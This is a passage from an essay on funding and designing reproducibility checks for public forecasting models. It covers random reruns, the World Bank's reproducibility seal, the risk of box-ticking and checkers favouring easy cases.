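Checks on public forecasts are harder to finance. Everyone who uses a forecast benefits when it is checked, so each user can wait for someone else to pay. Brodeur and Barbarioli see the same problem among publishers and want the US National Science Foundation to pay for the first three years, after which publishers, universities and others would share the costs. Forecasting groups have fewer and richer users. The foundations that already fund these groups could add money for checking to each grant and pay it directly to the checker.

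A funder could rerun a random fifth of its mid-sized models. This would cost about a fifth as much as rerunning all of them, keep most of the deterrent effect, and show the funder how often its models are wrong. The World Bank used a similar approach in the first year of its reproducibility policy, when it encouraged all working-paper authors to submit a reproducibility package but required one from only a random 20%.

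### The risk of box-ticking

A standard can turn into a form that people fill in without thinking. *A New Hope*, an account of the Institute for Replication's audit, warns that large-scale "box-checking" would quickly become superficial and careless. The rerun level is most at risk of this because it has a clear pass mark. The World Bank prints a "Reproducible Research" seal on the cover of papers that pass, but its reviewers' protocol expressly excludes the quality of the data, methods and code. A hurried reader could easily mistake the seal for an endorsement of the findings. A label such as "code reruns; inputs not reviewed" would be harder to misread.

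Checkers can also come to favour easy cases. About a quarter of the Institute for Replication's teams chose their article partly for how long its results took to reproduce, and about a fifth partly for the size of the replication package. That is sensible for volunteers, but a funder that counts completed checks would reward paid staff for doing the same. The funder should assign the models itself, either at random or by how much is at stake.

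The files can also change after the check. One World Bank department used to let authors publish their own packages after its staff had verified them. The published versions often no longer worked because authors had revised the files or left some out. The Bank's staff now publish the verified copy. A funder can do the same by having the checker, rather than the modeller, deposit the final version in the archive.
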